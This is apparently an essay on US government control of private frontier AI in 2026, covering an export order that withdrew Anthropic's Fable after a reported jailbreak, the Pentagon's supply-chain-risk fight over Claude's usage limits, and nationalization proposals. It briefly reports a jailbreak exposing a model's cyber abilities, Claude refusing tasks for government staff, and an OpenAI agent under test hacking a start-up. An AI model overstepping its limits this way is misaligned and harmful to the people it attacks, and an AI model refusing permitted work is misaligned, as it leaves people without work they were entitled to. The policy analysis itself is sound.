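Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a deemed export requires someone to release technology to a foreigner. A Fable user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights or the source code. The department could reply that a rival laboratory can use distillation, which means asking a model a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. But the regulations exclude ordinary compiled programs from deemed exports, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from them. If the possibility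 of copying does not make sharing a compiled program a deemed export, it is hard to see why it should make access to a chatbot one.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so a court may never decide the question.

These are serious objections to the order, but they weaken the general argument much less. If existing law does not cover remote access, Congress can pass a law that does, as it did for reactor fuel. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) finds the order's legal basis at least plausible on its face, unlike that of the Pentagon's earlier designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. He still thinks Congress must set standards and a process if the federal government wants to switch models on and off.

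Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. Its obedience on 12 June is weak evidence of this, since it faced the threat of prosecution, but Amodei had published much the same opinion days before the letter arrived.

Authority also depends on how officials exercise it, and the government's case was weaker on this point. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not need to. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but that a letter telling a company it needs a licence does not require their formal approval. That may be procedurally correct, but it left a very large decision with one department, which gave the company no written reasons and could change the terms when it liked. Gregory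 Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was increasingly making policy through private letters to single companies.

### The power to stop a company

The evidence on this condition is strong. Within five hours of receiving the letter, Anthropic withdrew a product that it said reached hundreds of millions of people.

Anthropic and its cloud hosts kept the power to stop the model, one of the six powers that make up custody, and no official touched a server. The government had power over Anthropic, which is enough for a steward as long as the company would rather obey than face prosecution.

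The power was clumsy, however. Lutnick's letter barred foreigners, but Anthropic could not tell them from Americans, so the models were shut down worldwide. Officials may well have expected that result, since they had been asking for a full withdrawal all day. The order also locked Anthropic's foreign staff out of the models for two weeks. Rozenshtein had warned that such a control could bar some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards. American hospitals, banks and software firms that were partners and wanted to use Mythos to find their own weak points also lost access until the government approved them.

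A state's power is also limited to the companies it can reach. Anthropic tested a range of models on the exploit from Amazon's report and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration. Lutnick's letter did not restrict one of these models, Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A state cannot recall copies of a model after its weights are published, and Axios noted at the end of June that Chinese developers were still publishing the weights of models that rivalled Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next strongest model.

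Each nuclear power is responsible for its own warheads, and nobody expects the United States to be steward of Russia's. In the same way, a state could be steward of the frontier models under its jurisdiction without being steward of all frontier AI. This works while the most dangerous models are on the servers of companies that some government can prosecute. It works less well as freely available models catch up, because withdrawing one model does little to protect people when equivalent models remain available.

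### Who knew enough to decide?

The information that prompted the order came from companies. Amazon found the jailbreak and its chief executive reported it. Axios credits his call and those of the other companies with the shutdown. Amazon had invested in Anthropic and sold access to its models, so it is hard to see a simple commercial motive for its warning. Axios does not name the other companies, but any rival laboratory among them would have had an obvious commercial motive.

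A government that oversees AI it does not own can end up serving whichever company contacts it first. It may also have to rely on the company it is supposed to judge, since Anthropic knew Fable far better than anyone in Washington did. This is a strong reason to doubt that a state can have the knowledge a steward needs.

Kessler rejected this account. He told the House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on an evaluation of the risk of spreading the model. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing centre, which is also part of the Commerce Department. He added that the government independently assesses frontier models.

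The timing makes that answer hard to accept in full. Jassy spoke to Bessent on Thursday, and Lutnick sent his letter on Friday afternoon. CAISI could have learned a good deal about the model before launch, and a skilled tester can try out one jailbreak in a few hours. Yet whatever its testers had found, the government had raised no objection to the release before it received Amazon's report on Thursday.

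CAISI's view, as far as it is known, does not obviously support the order either. According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is the company's summary, published on the day the two sides ended their dispute, and safeguards can be strong overall but still have a gap. If the summary is accurate, though, the department's technical experts thought highly of safeguards that the department had considered too weak to allow.

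Most of the other public evidence also favours Anthropic, but the company itself supplied most of it. Anthropic found that its small Claude Haiku 4.5 model could reproduce the one working exploit. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read a copy of Amazon's report that she got from Anthropic. She told Axios that the government's response seemed out of line with the report, because the researchers had asked the sort of questions that defenders ask all the time.

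The government has a better argument than these tests suggest. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not worry the administration in the same way because they fell below the bar that Mythos had set. Even a serious flaw in a weak model's guardrails exposes little. Fable's guardrails were all that kept Mythos's abilities from the public, so a minor flaw could be a reason to expect a worse one. Anthropic's experiments show only what Amazon's jailbreak produced, and the company itself says that somebody will probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, which opens up a wide range of dangerous abilities.

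Officials may also have known things that no company could. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model* cites a Semafor report that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the method. How officials reached that suspicion is unclear. Anthropic said that officials had never raised it in their talks, and that the company blocks access from China. If the suspicion was right, the order looks much more reasonable. It would also show that a state can know more than a laboratory about some threats, because intelligence agencies watch the attackers while a laboratory mostly watches its own users.

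A state needs its own testers, access to the model and its safeguards, and someone who can say how likely an attack is. It does not need to understand the model as well as its makers do. In June 2026 the government had some of these things, but outsiders could not check how it used them. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick to ask which evaluations lay behind the order, who had prepared them, and whether the department had judged all models by the same standard. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) also asks what would lead the department to lift the restriction, a question that a steward who knew enough to impose it should have been able to answer quickly.

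### An order against foreigners

Most people who might suffer from an AI-assisted cyberattack are not Americans, nor are most who might benefit from the model. An order that excludes all of them because they are foreign seems a poor example of acting on their behalf.

Jimmy Goodrich, a specialist at the University of California, told Reuters that the order "was not well thought-out" and that it stopped even Canadians and Britons at Anthropic from doing research. Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* presents him as one of several experts who support export controls on advanced AI but were puzzled by the order. Access also returned to American organizations first and to foreign Glasswing partners later. When the controls ended, Lutnick spoke of strengthening "America's leadership in AI", and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff,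 praised a "foundation of America First".

The idea of keeping foreigners away from such models also predated the jailbreak. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model*, cites a source who says that during early discussions of a presidential order on AI, somebody proposed banning foreign nationals from working on them, though the ban never reached a draft.

A state can, however, serve itself and others with the same act. Bull's great powers served their own interests by managing the balance of power. Companies and public services in many countries run the same software, so keeping a tool for attacking it away from criminals protects foreigners too. Because Anthropic shut the models down for everybody, people in Nigeria or France got the same protection from misuse as Americans.

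That was a side effect, though, and an order can benefit people whose interests nobody considered. A better test of stewardship is whether the restriction matched the danger. The regulation that Lutnick cited deals with military intelligence in named countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. An order limited to such users would have been quite easy to defend as stewardship, if Anthropic could have identified them, since it would have protected other countries as well as the United States. Instead the order put a British safety researcher in the same category as a Chinese intelligence officer. The best excuse is that officials acted in a hurry and in practice wanted both models off for everyone. But in that case they chose a legal tool that fitted their purpose badly, and allies suffered some of the consequences.

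Answerability is a further problem that the four conditions do not quite capture. A government could act for foreigners out of goodwill and never have to explain itself to them. American companies could sue over the June order and members of Congress could demand reasons from Lutnick, but allied governments had no comparable way to contest it. In the nuclear case, the non-nuclear states at least signed a treaty and meet the nuclear powers regularly to complain about it. The fourth condition should therefore require the state to act for others under an arrangement that lets them object.

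A state could still act as steward of private AI. One emergency order isn't enough to establish or refute a practice, and British testers had already worked on Fable's safeguards alongside American ones. If allied testing centres regularly had a say in when a model is too dangerous to release, there could be a much stronger case that a later order served more than one country. The events of June showed that the United States could control a private model for its own security, but not that it was acting as a steward for the world.

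### From a private letter to a public process

Anthropic objected more to how the government issued the order than to its power to issue it. In its statement of 12 June, the company asked for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei's essay earlier that month had proposed that the government be able to block or deter a release if outside assessors find the risk unacceptable, with protection against political favouritism. The worry about favouritism had some basis, since Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, welcomed the export order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. A company also has selfish reasons to want clear rules, because its investors dislike sudden shutdowns, but that doesn't make the rules a bad idea.

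The government answers that it may have to act before a formal process can finish. A source familiar with its thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness", and that the order would never have happened if the company had paused access or moved to fix the flaw. Kessler told Congress that he did not think more regulation meant more national security. Speed is a fair concern when attackers can use a jailbreak within minutes. But a statute could let officials stop a model at once and still require them to give reasons and hear the company within a few days. An emergency does not justify keeping those reasons secret afterwards.

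The closest thing to a process in June was an executive order that Trump had signed on the 2nd. It asks developers to let the government examine models with advanced cyber abilities up to 30 days before release, and to choose trusted early users together with officials. Participation is voluntary, though less so in practice after the Fable episode. When a member of the House committee asked how the government would get the next laboratory to come forward, Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal". OpenAI had already limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of customers at the government's request, which it called a short-term step. One person told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime".

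Such a regime can give the state power and some knowledge without settling its authority. The executive order set an August deadline for standard tests of new models' security risks. The administration discussed testing rules with the companies that month but did not publish them. A laboratory can comply with rules that officials have shown it in private, but its customers, Congress and other governments can't tell whether officials apply the same rules to every laboratory, or whether the rules would have caught the problem in Fable. Publishing the whole test might help people cheat on it, but the government could still publish what level of danger leads to a delay and who decides.

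CAISI would presumably do much of the testing. In June, Anthropic promised government testers expanded early access to its strongest models and the safeguards around them, along with computing power and company staff to work beside the testers. This should make the government's judgment better informed, but the testers would depend on the companies for much of what they need. To be independent, they will need enough expert staff and money of their own.

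In July two members of Congress, Ted Lieu, a Democrat who had signed the letter to Lutnick, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) links the bill to an incident in which an OpenAI agent under test hacked a technology start-up. This danger differs from the one in June. Export controls restrict who can get a model from a company, so they do little against a system that does harm from inside the company's own test environment, before any customer has it.

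On 4 October, five days after the heads of six companies signed a voluntary White House Accord, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*, 2026). The force has 120 days to produce a report. Clayton's position should help it learn what foreign attackers are doing with AI models, knowledge that the laboratories lack. An intelligence chief is a less natural choice to lead a body that has to give its reasons in public or listen to other countries' objections.

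## Who decides how AI is used, and whether the state should own it

The US government got Fable 5 switched off in June 2026 by threatening its owner with prosecution. A threat can be enough to stop a model because the company only has to give in once. Getting a model to do a particular job on the government's terms takes more. Officials need a working copy, people who can maintain and replace it, and a supplier who has either agreed to the use or cannot prevent it.

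The president has both powers over American nuclear warheads. The best evidence on whether a government can have both over a private company's model comes from a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. It began before the Fable order, when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for two purposes.

### Two uses that Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of the two court cases, set out the history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into its work. The Pentagon was already using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers with looser rules than the public version. Those rules allowed analysing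 foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which broadly means letting the model kill without a human decision.

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth required a similar clause in all of the department's AI contracts.

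Anthropic gave a different reason for each refusal. It said Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could cause. This is a manufacturer's warning about its product, which a better model might make unnecessary. On surveillance, the company argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. A law professor or a senator could judge that argument at least as well as a software company can.

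Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By the company's undisputed account, Hegseth praised Claude and called the concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that the company could not in good conscience agree.

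### What the Defense Production Act could compel

Of Hegseth's two threats, only the second, which would have forced Anthropic to stay, was an attempt to command how its AI was used. The first would have thrown the company out.

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, early in the Korean War. It lets the president require companies to accept contracts that he considers necessary for national defence and to fill them before other orders. He can also direct how companies allocate materials and services, and a company that wilfully refuses commits a crime. The Act could certainly have given the Pentagon priority over other customers for access to Claude.

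It is less clear that the Pentagon could have used the Act to change the terms of sale. The Commerce Department's regulations generally let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet its regularly established terms or wants something it does not supply. Anthropic could have argued that its two restrictions were established terms, because the military had used Claude under them from the start, and that it had never sold an unrestricted Claude. The Pentagon could have answered that Congress wrote the Act to override ordinary commercial preferences in an emergency, and that the regulations let the Commerce Department require a supplier to accept such an order anyway.

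The answer might well depend on whether the restrictions were in the contract or in the model's training. Lin found that the usage policy for Claude Gov was purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it. An order striking out the policy would have required Anthropic to supply the same model on different terms. But if a model has been trained to refuse the prohibited work, the government needs the company to train another one, which is much closer to forcing it to design a new product. Engineers who object could resign, or do the work badly in ways that officials would struggle to prove.

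Hegseth chose to exclude Anthropic instead, so no court has had to decide. Lin did notice the contradiction, though. Invoking the Act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security only days before Hegseth declared it a threat.

### Two designations and two rulings

A little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had normally kept for firms tied to foreign adversaries. He also barred anyone who did business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence.

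The formal designations followed on 3 March and relied on two laws. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code covers the Pentagon's national security systems. Section 4713 of title 41 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers federal purchasing more widely. Anthropic challenged the section 3252 designation and the two public directives in San Francisco, and the section 4713 designation in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

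Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She had three grounds, each sufficient by itself (National Law Review, *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"*, 2026).

Lin's first ground was the First Amendment. She held that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it. Her main evidence was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei. He wrote that the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly, and that it would hardly have kept negotiating if speech had been the problem. But on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and told him they were "very close here". Lin concluded that officials were willing to make a private deal with the company after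 making an example of it in public.

Her second ground was that Anthropic got no notice or hearing before a permanent ban. A hearing might have corrected a mistake in Michael's memo. He feared that Anthropic could disable Claude, or change how it behaved, during a military operation. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts or alter a model once it is on the department's systems. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* quotes Lin's view that the company could have "readily dispelled" the misunderstanding.

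Lin's third ground was statutory. Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she did not think an American supplier became an adversary by insisting on a contract term. She also found nothing in the section that allowed a secretary to forbid defence contractors all dealings with a company. She found the decision arbitrary as well. Her order still left the Pentagon free to buy AI from someone else.

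On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one, in an opinion written by Judge Gregory Katsas and joined by Judge Neomi Rao. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that section 4713 has a wider definition, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. Katsas held that training a model to refuse certain tasks is manipulation in this sense. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but said the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

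The majority worried that a defence system that relied on Claude might "fail to engage" when needed, as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Katsas pointed out that Claude had refused tasks for government users before, and that the two sides had disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation.

Those incidents look milder in Lin's order. She describes one set of refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where staff were using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. She also says that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation, and that Amodei then confirmed the company had no objection. Katsas's general point was still reasonable, because Anthropic cannot change a model after delivery but does decide how to train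 the next one. The Pentagon tests each new model before using it, but those tests might miss a refusal that occurs only in an unusual situation.

The majority also accepted that Hegseth had no reasonable option milder than exclusion, because reviewing Claude's uses system by system would have been slow and uncertain. They doubted that the label had done Anthropic much harm, since the company's reported valuation had later passed $900 billion. Given the need for speed, they thought a chance to contest the decision afterwards was enough. They also found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract term, not to punish Anthropic for its opinions.

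Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "otherwise manipulate" in light of the neighboring words "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and concluded that Congress meant deliberate subversion or deceit. A company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product does neither. She warned that, on the majority's reading, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands or risk being treated as a national security threat under the law. National Law Review gives the example of a software company that can cut off customers who do not pay. On the same reading, that company might also be a supply chain risk, because it can "deny" the government access.

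Both rulings can stand because they concern different orders under different laws. A company that doesn't qualify as an "adversary" who subverts a system under one law may still be a "person" who manipulates one under the other. Katsas said he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law. Before he ruled, the government had similarly told the appeals court that the two designations were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but those contractors can still use it elsewhere.

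Different statutory wording explains the legal split between the two courts, but not their disagreement about motive. Hegseth issued both formal designations on the same day, after the same quarrel. Lin thought he acted because Anthropic had criticized the government in public, while the D.C. majority thought he acted because the company had refused a contract term. Lin's account explains Michael's memo better, but the majority can point out that the Pentagon kept doing business with Anthropic during its years of public advocacy on AI safety.

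The D.C. ruling may not last. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the same panel or the full court to rehear the case (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed this on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by then. In San Francisco, Lin's injunction was permanent and the government had 60 days to appeal. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, written after the September decision, reported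 no further action in the San Francisco case.

### Did the Pentagon get the use it wanted?

It did not get it from Anthropic. The day after the company's shares began trading in November, Michael again called Anthropic a supply chain risk on CNBC. Asked whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he said "not for sort of war activities", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. This is hard to reconcile with the court record, in which the company had offered to drop everything except its two restrictions, so he may have been describing the older terms.

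For a while the Pentagon kept using Claude on terms it had called unacceptable. Hegseth announced that Anthropic would continue its service for up to six months, and Trump threatened criminal consequences if the company did not help. CNBC reported that the military used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. But Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with a handover, so the company's continued service is weak evidence that threats can make an unwilling supplier cooperate.

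The Pentagon's leverage over Anthropic was that it could turn to another supplier. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break. Amodei told his staff that the safety arrangements in that deal were "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge of a rival. If another company accepts the Pentagon's terms and its models are about as good, the Pentagon loses little by excluding Anthropic, even though it still has no power to compel an unwilling company.

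This stops working if all the leading laboratories refuse the same use, or if one of them has something the others lack. The government came close to the second situation with Mythos, which had no obvious substitute, so it bargained. In April, while its lawyers were defending the ban, White House officials were discussing collaboration with Amodei, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun to deploy the model.

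### Elected officials and a company's conscience

The Pentagon has a serious argument from democracy. Voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces, and Congress decides what those forces may lawfully do, but nobody elected Amodei. The D.C. majority took much the same view, saying that the president and the secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing risks" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Another company might also have worse moral judgment than Anthropic. A supplier that opposed arming a particular ally could use the same freedom to weaken a policy that Congress had approved.

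Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that courts should review claims of national security, but he thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. A commander does not want to discover during an attack that the supplier's policy forbids using the software. Thayer had already taken the Pentagon's side by filing a brief for it in the D.C. case.

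Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions, and Anthropic did not claim any power to command. He said that his exceptions "relate to high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making", as quoted in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. A citizen who refuses to sell the army a tool for spying on other citizens has not overruled an election, and much of freedom consists in being able to refuse the government things it could lawfully use. The phrase "all lawful uses" also depends heavily on the law being up to date, and Anthropic's complaint about surveillance was that the law was out of date.

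Michael's testimony about a December 2025 meeting helps the Pentagon's case. He said Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the restrictions. Anthropic may have meant to be flexible, but the military can plan around a fixed limit agreed in advance, whereas a call during an operation would give the company's executives a part in the decision. So Anthropic had a good claim to refuse the two uses outright, but a much weaker one to approve them case by case.

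Anthropic can also refuse to sell to the Pentagon without deciding what the state may do, as long as the Pentagon can find another supplier. If it can't, a handful of companies are in effect setting limits on the armed forces that no legislature has voted for, even if the limits are good. Congress could leave companies less to decide by writing the rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons itself. Some people go further and want the state to own the models.

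### The 1946 argument for public ownership

The classic argument for owning a dangerous technology appeared in March 1946, in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report. Five consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and led by David Lilienthal, the future chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote it for a committee headed by Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state.

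The obvious plan at the time was for states to promise not to build bombs and to let inspectors check. The consultants thought this would fail, for reasons that build on one another:

1. Most of the steps that produce fuel for peaceful reactors also produce material for bombs.
2. Inspectors would therefore have to watch a whole industry and guess at the intentions behind lawful work.
3. As long as rival nations ran the plants, each would have reason to suspect the others and to get ready to break the agreement first.
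4. Inspectors who only policed other people's work would fall behind the science, and the job would not attract able people.
5. So an international authority should own or control the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants itself, leaving safer activities to nations under licence.

This would make cheating much easier to recognize. If only the authority may run an enrichment plant, anyone else's plant is a violation, whatever its owner says it is for. Katsas's reading of section 4713 has a similar appeal, since officials need not work out why a supplier restricted its product. The consultants also wanted to spread the plants among countries, so that no government could gain a decisive lead by seizing the ones on its soil, and other governments would have time to respond.

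Bernard Baruch took a revised plan to the United Nations in June 1946, adding penalties that no great power could veto. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the weapons first, and the plan failed. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states later adopted the kind of inspections that the consultants had thought insufficient. These inspections have worked better than their 1946 argument would suggest, though Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors were visiting its declared sites.

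The first, second and fourth steps apply to AI quite well. Defenders and attackers can use the same weights, intentions are hard to read from a training run, and government testers depend on the companies they test. The fifth step is harder to apply. Large clusters of chips might fill the role of the mines and plants, because they are expensive and difficult to hide, but a stolen or published model can run elsewhere on far less equipment than it took to train. The consultants were also relying on a distinction between safe and dangerous activities, which they hoped to create partly by "denaturing" nuclear fuel to make it useless for bombs. Denaturing proved less effective than they had hoped, and nobody has a dependable equivalent for a general-purpose model.

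The report is also hard to cite in support of a government taking over its own country's laboratories, because the third step in its argument is that national ownership is part of the problem. Congress chose national ownership anyway in 1946, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

### Who would own, hold and use the models

Full nationalization would make the government the legal owner of the models, and it would require a new law. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to prevent a wartime strike, because Congress had not authorized it. The Defense Production Act originally allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. The Constitution would also require the government to pay fair compensation. Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026 valued it at almost $2 trillion, and buying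 it would not give the government OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

Soft nationalization, in which the state gradually gains control of AI laboratories without owning them, avoids the cost of a takeover. In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), written for the research group Convergence Analysis, Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke expect Washington to take this course and think an outright takeover less likely. Security clearances, contracts, export licences and early access for government testers can together give the government considerable control. The events of 2026 fit this prediction fairly well, but the Pentagon dispute also shows a weakness in it, because most of these measures let officials block or punish a company and few let them compel it to do the work they want.

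An equity stake may give the state very little control. In August 2025 the US government took about 10 percent of the chip maker Intel, with no seat on the board. A similar holding in Anthropic would be worth roughly $200 billion at its November value and would give the Pentagon no right to use Claude for anything. A "golden share", by contrast, carries special rights however small it is. The one the government obtained in US Steel in 2025 mainly lets it block certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters.

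Other proposals would centralise AI development. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of thinking. The commission wanted long-term contracts for the leading companies and top priority for supplies under the Defense Production Act. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that some kind of government project would exist by 2027 or 2028, because he did not believe start-ups could protect such a technology from foreign spies. He thought the companies might stay on in a role like a defence contractor's.

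In a 2025 paper on four institutions for governing frontier AI, AI governance researcher Haydn Belfield proposes that the United States and its allies carry out the largest training runs through a public-private partnership. He argues that this could be more legitimate, more secure, safer, less adversarial, more peaceful and less open to misuse than projects led by technology companies or a single state. The partnership would operate alongside domestic regulation, an international inspection agency and an agreement to restrict advanced chips.

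| Proposal | Who owns the models | Who has copies | Who decides on their use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full nationalization | The state | A state laboratory, perhaps with a contractor running it | The executive, within the law |
| Soft nationalization | The company | The company and its cloud hosts, with more government access | The company, under growing official pressure |
| Minority equity stake | The company, which the state partly owns | The company and its cloud hosts | The company, unless the shares carry special rights |
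| Single national project | The state, or companies under contract to it | One project at secure sites | Mainly the government that pays for it |
| Allied partnership | Whoever the partners agree on | The joint project | Governments and companies under shared rules |

Belfield's criteria are useful because they separate demands that people tend to make of ownership all at once. A national project in a guarded building might do well on security but badly on legitimacy, at least among foreigners. An allied partnership should be more legitimate, since allied governments would have the say they lacked in June. It would probably do less well on the non-adversarial criterion, because it would exclude China. The partnership would still have to decide whether one member could use the model for a purpose that another rejects, which is also the issue in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

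### Objections to a state laboratory

The strongest objection to state ownership is that it would concentrate power. A private laboratory could refuse to help with mass surveillance in 2026 because it did not belong to the government. If the state had owned Claude, the question would have gone up the chain of command, and outsiders might never have heard about it. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research organization Forethought tentatively argue against merging the Western efforts, mainly because whoever controlled the only project would have so much power.

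Supporters of public ownership can reply that private power is concentrated too, and that a public body answers to Congress, auditors and voters. This is a good reply where those checks work. But the court in San Francisco was able to check the executive partly because Anthropic could sue. A government department has no First Amendment rights against the government, and its staff have weaker ones than other citizens because, as Lin explained in the order, the Supreme Court gives the state more room to restrict speech when it acts as an employer. Engineers in a nationalized laboratory who thought a model was unsafe could lose some of the legal protection that let their company say so in public. Any law creating such a laboratory would need to give them a protected way to object.

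It is also unclear whether the government could run the AI companies well. Their value lies largely in their staff, who can leave. The contractor-run bomb plants only partly answer this concern, since Hanford made one material for one customer. AI laboratories improve their models partly by selling them to millions of people, and that revenue pays for the next round of training. A state laboratory could keep selling its models, but it would then compete with private firms or replace them.

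A national project might also speed up the race between states. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that if the United States tried to build a decisive advantage at a large, visible site, a rival would react and might well sabotage it. Supporters answer that states are already racing and that a single project would at least stop American companies from racing each other. Merging the companies would remove the pressure to beat each other to market, but it may well increase the pressure to beat China, because a government that announces a national project stakes its prestige on it as well as its money.

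The last objection comes from the history of the Atomic Energy Commission. The commission had to both promote nuclear power and keep it safe, and critics complained that it usually put promotion first. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave responsibility for safety to a separate body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A government that owned AI models could and should separate the two jobs from the start. But even a small stake can create the conflict. When Michael repeated his warning about Anthropic in November, the shares were falling, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, complained about the timing. The government then had only a public relations problem. If it had owned a tenth of the company, an official who called the product a danger would also have been talking down the value of a public asset.

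## Whether states answer for what private AI companies do

A government that took over an AI laboratory might have to answer to other countries for harm the laboratory's models caused abroad, but it is less clear that any government has to answer for such harm while the laboratory is private.

International law handles this question through attribution, the rules that decide when an act counts as the act of a state. It needs such rules because a state is an abstraction and can act only through people (Milanovic 2020). The standard statement of them is *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a group of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly. Courts and governments rely heavily on the commission's articles, although they are not a treaty.

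Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act only if the conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. A company can therefore do serious damage abroad without its home state having committed a wrongful act.

### When a company's act is also the state's

In its commentary on the articles, the International Law Commission rejects making a state answerable for every person and company linked to it by nationality or incorporation, partly to respect the autonomy of people who act on their own account. OpenAI is an American company, but that alone doesn't make its conduct the conduct of the United States. Articles 5, 8 and 11 contain the exceptions that matter most for companies.

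Under Article 5, a company's conduct counts as the state's if the law empowers the company to exercise governmental authority and it is acting in that capacity at the time. A firm that runs a prison under a statute is a typical example. An AI company would also meet this test if the law empowered it to decide visa applications using its model, but only for those decisions.

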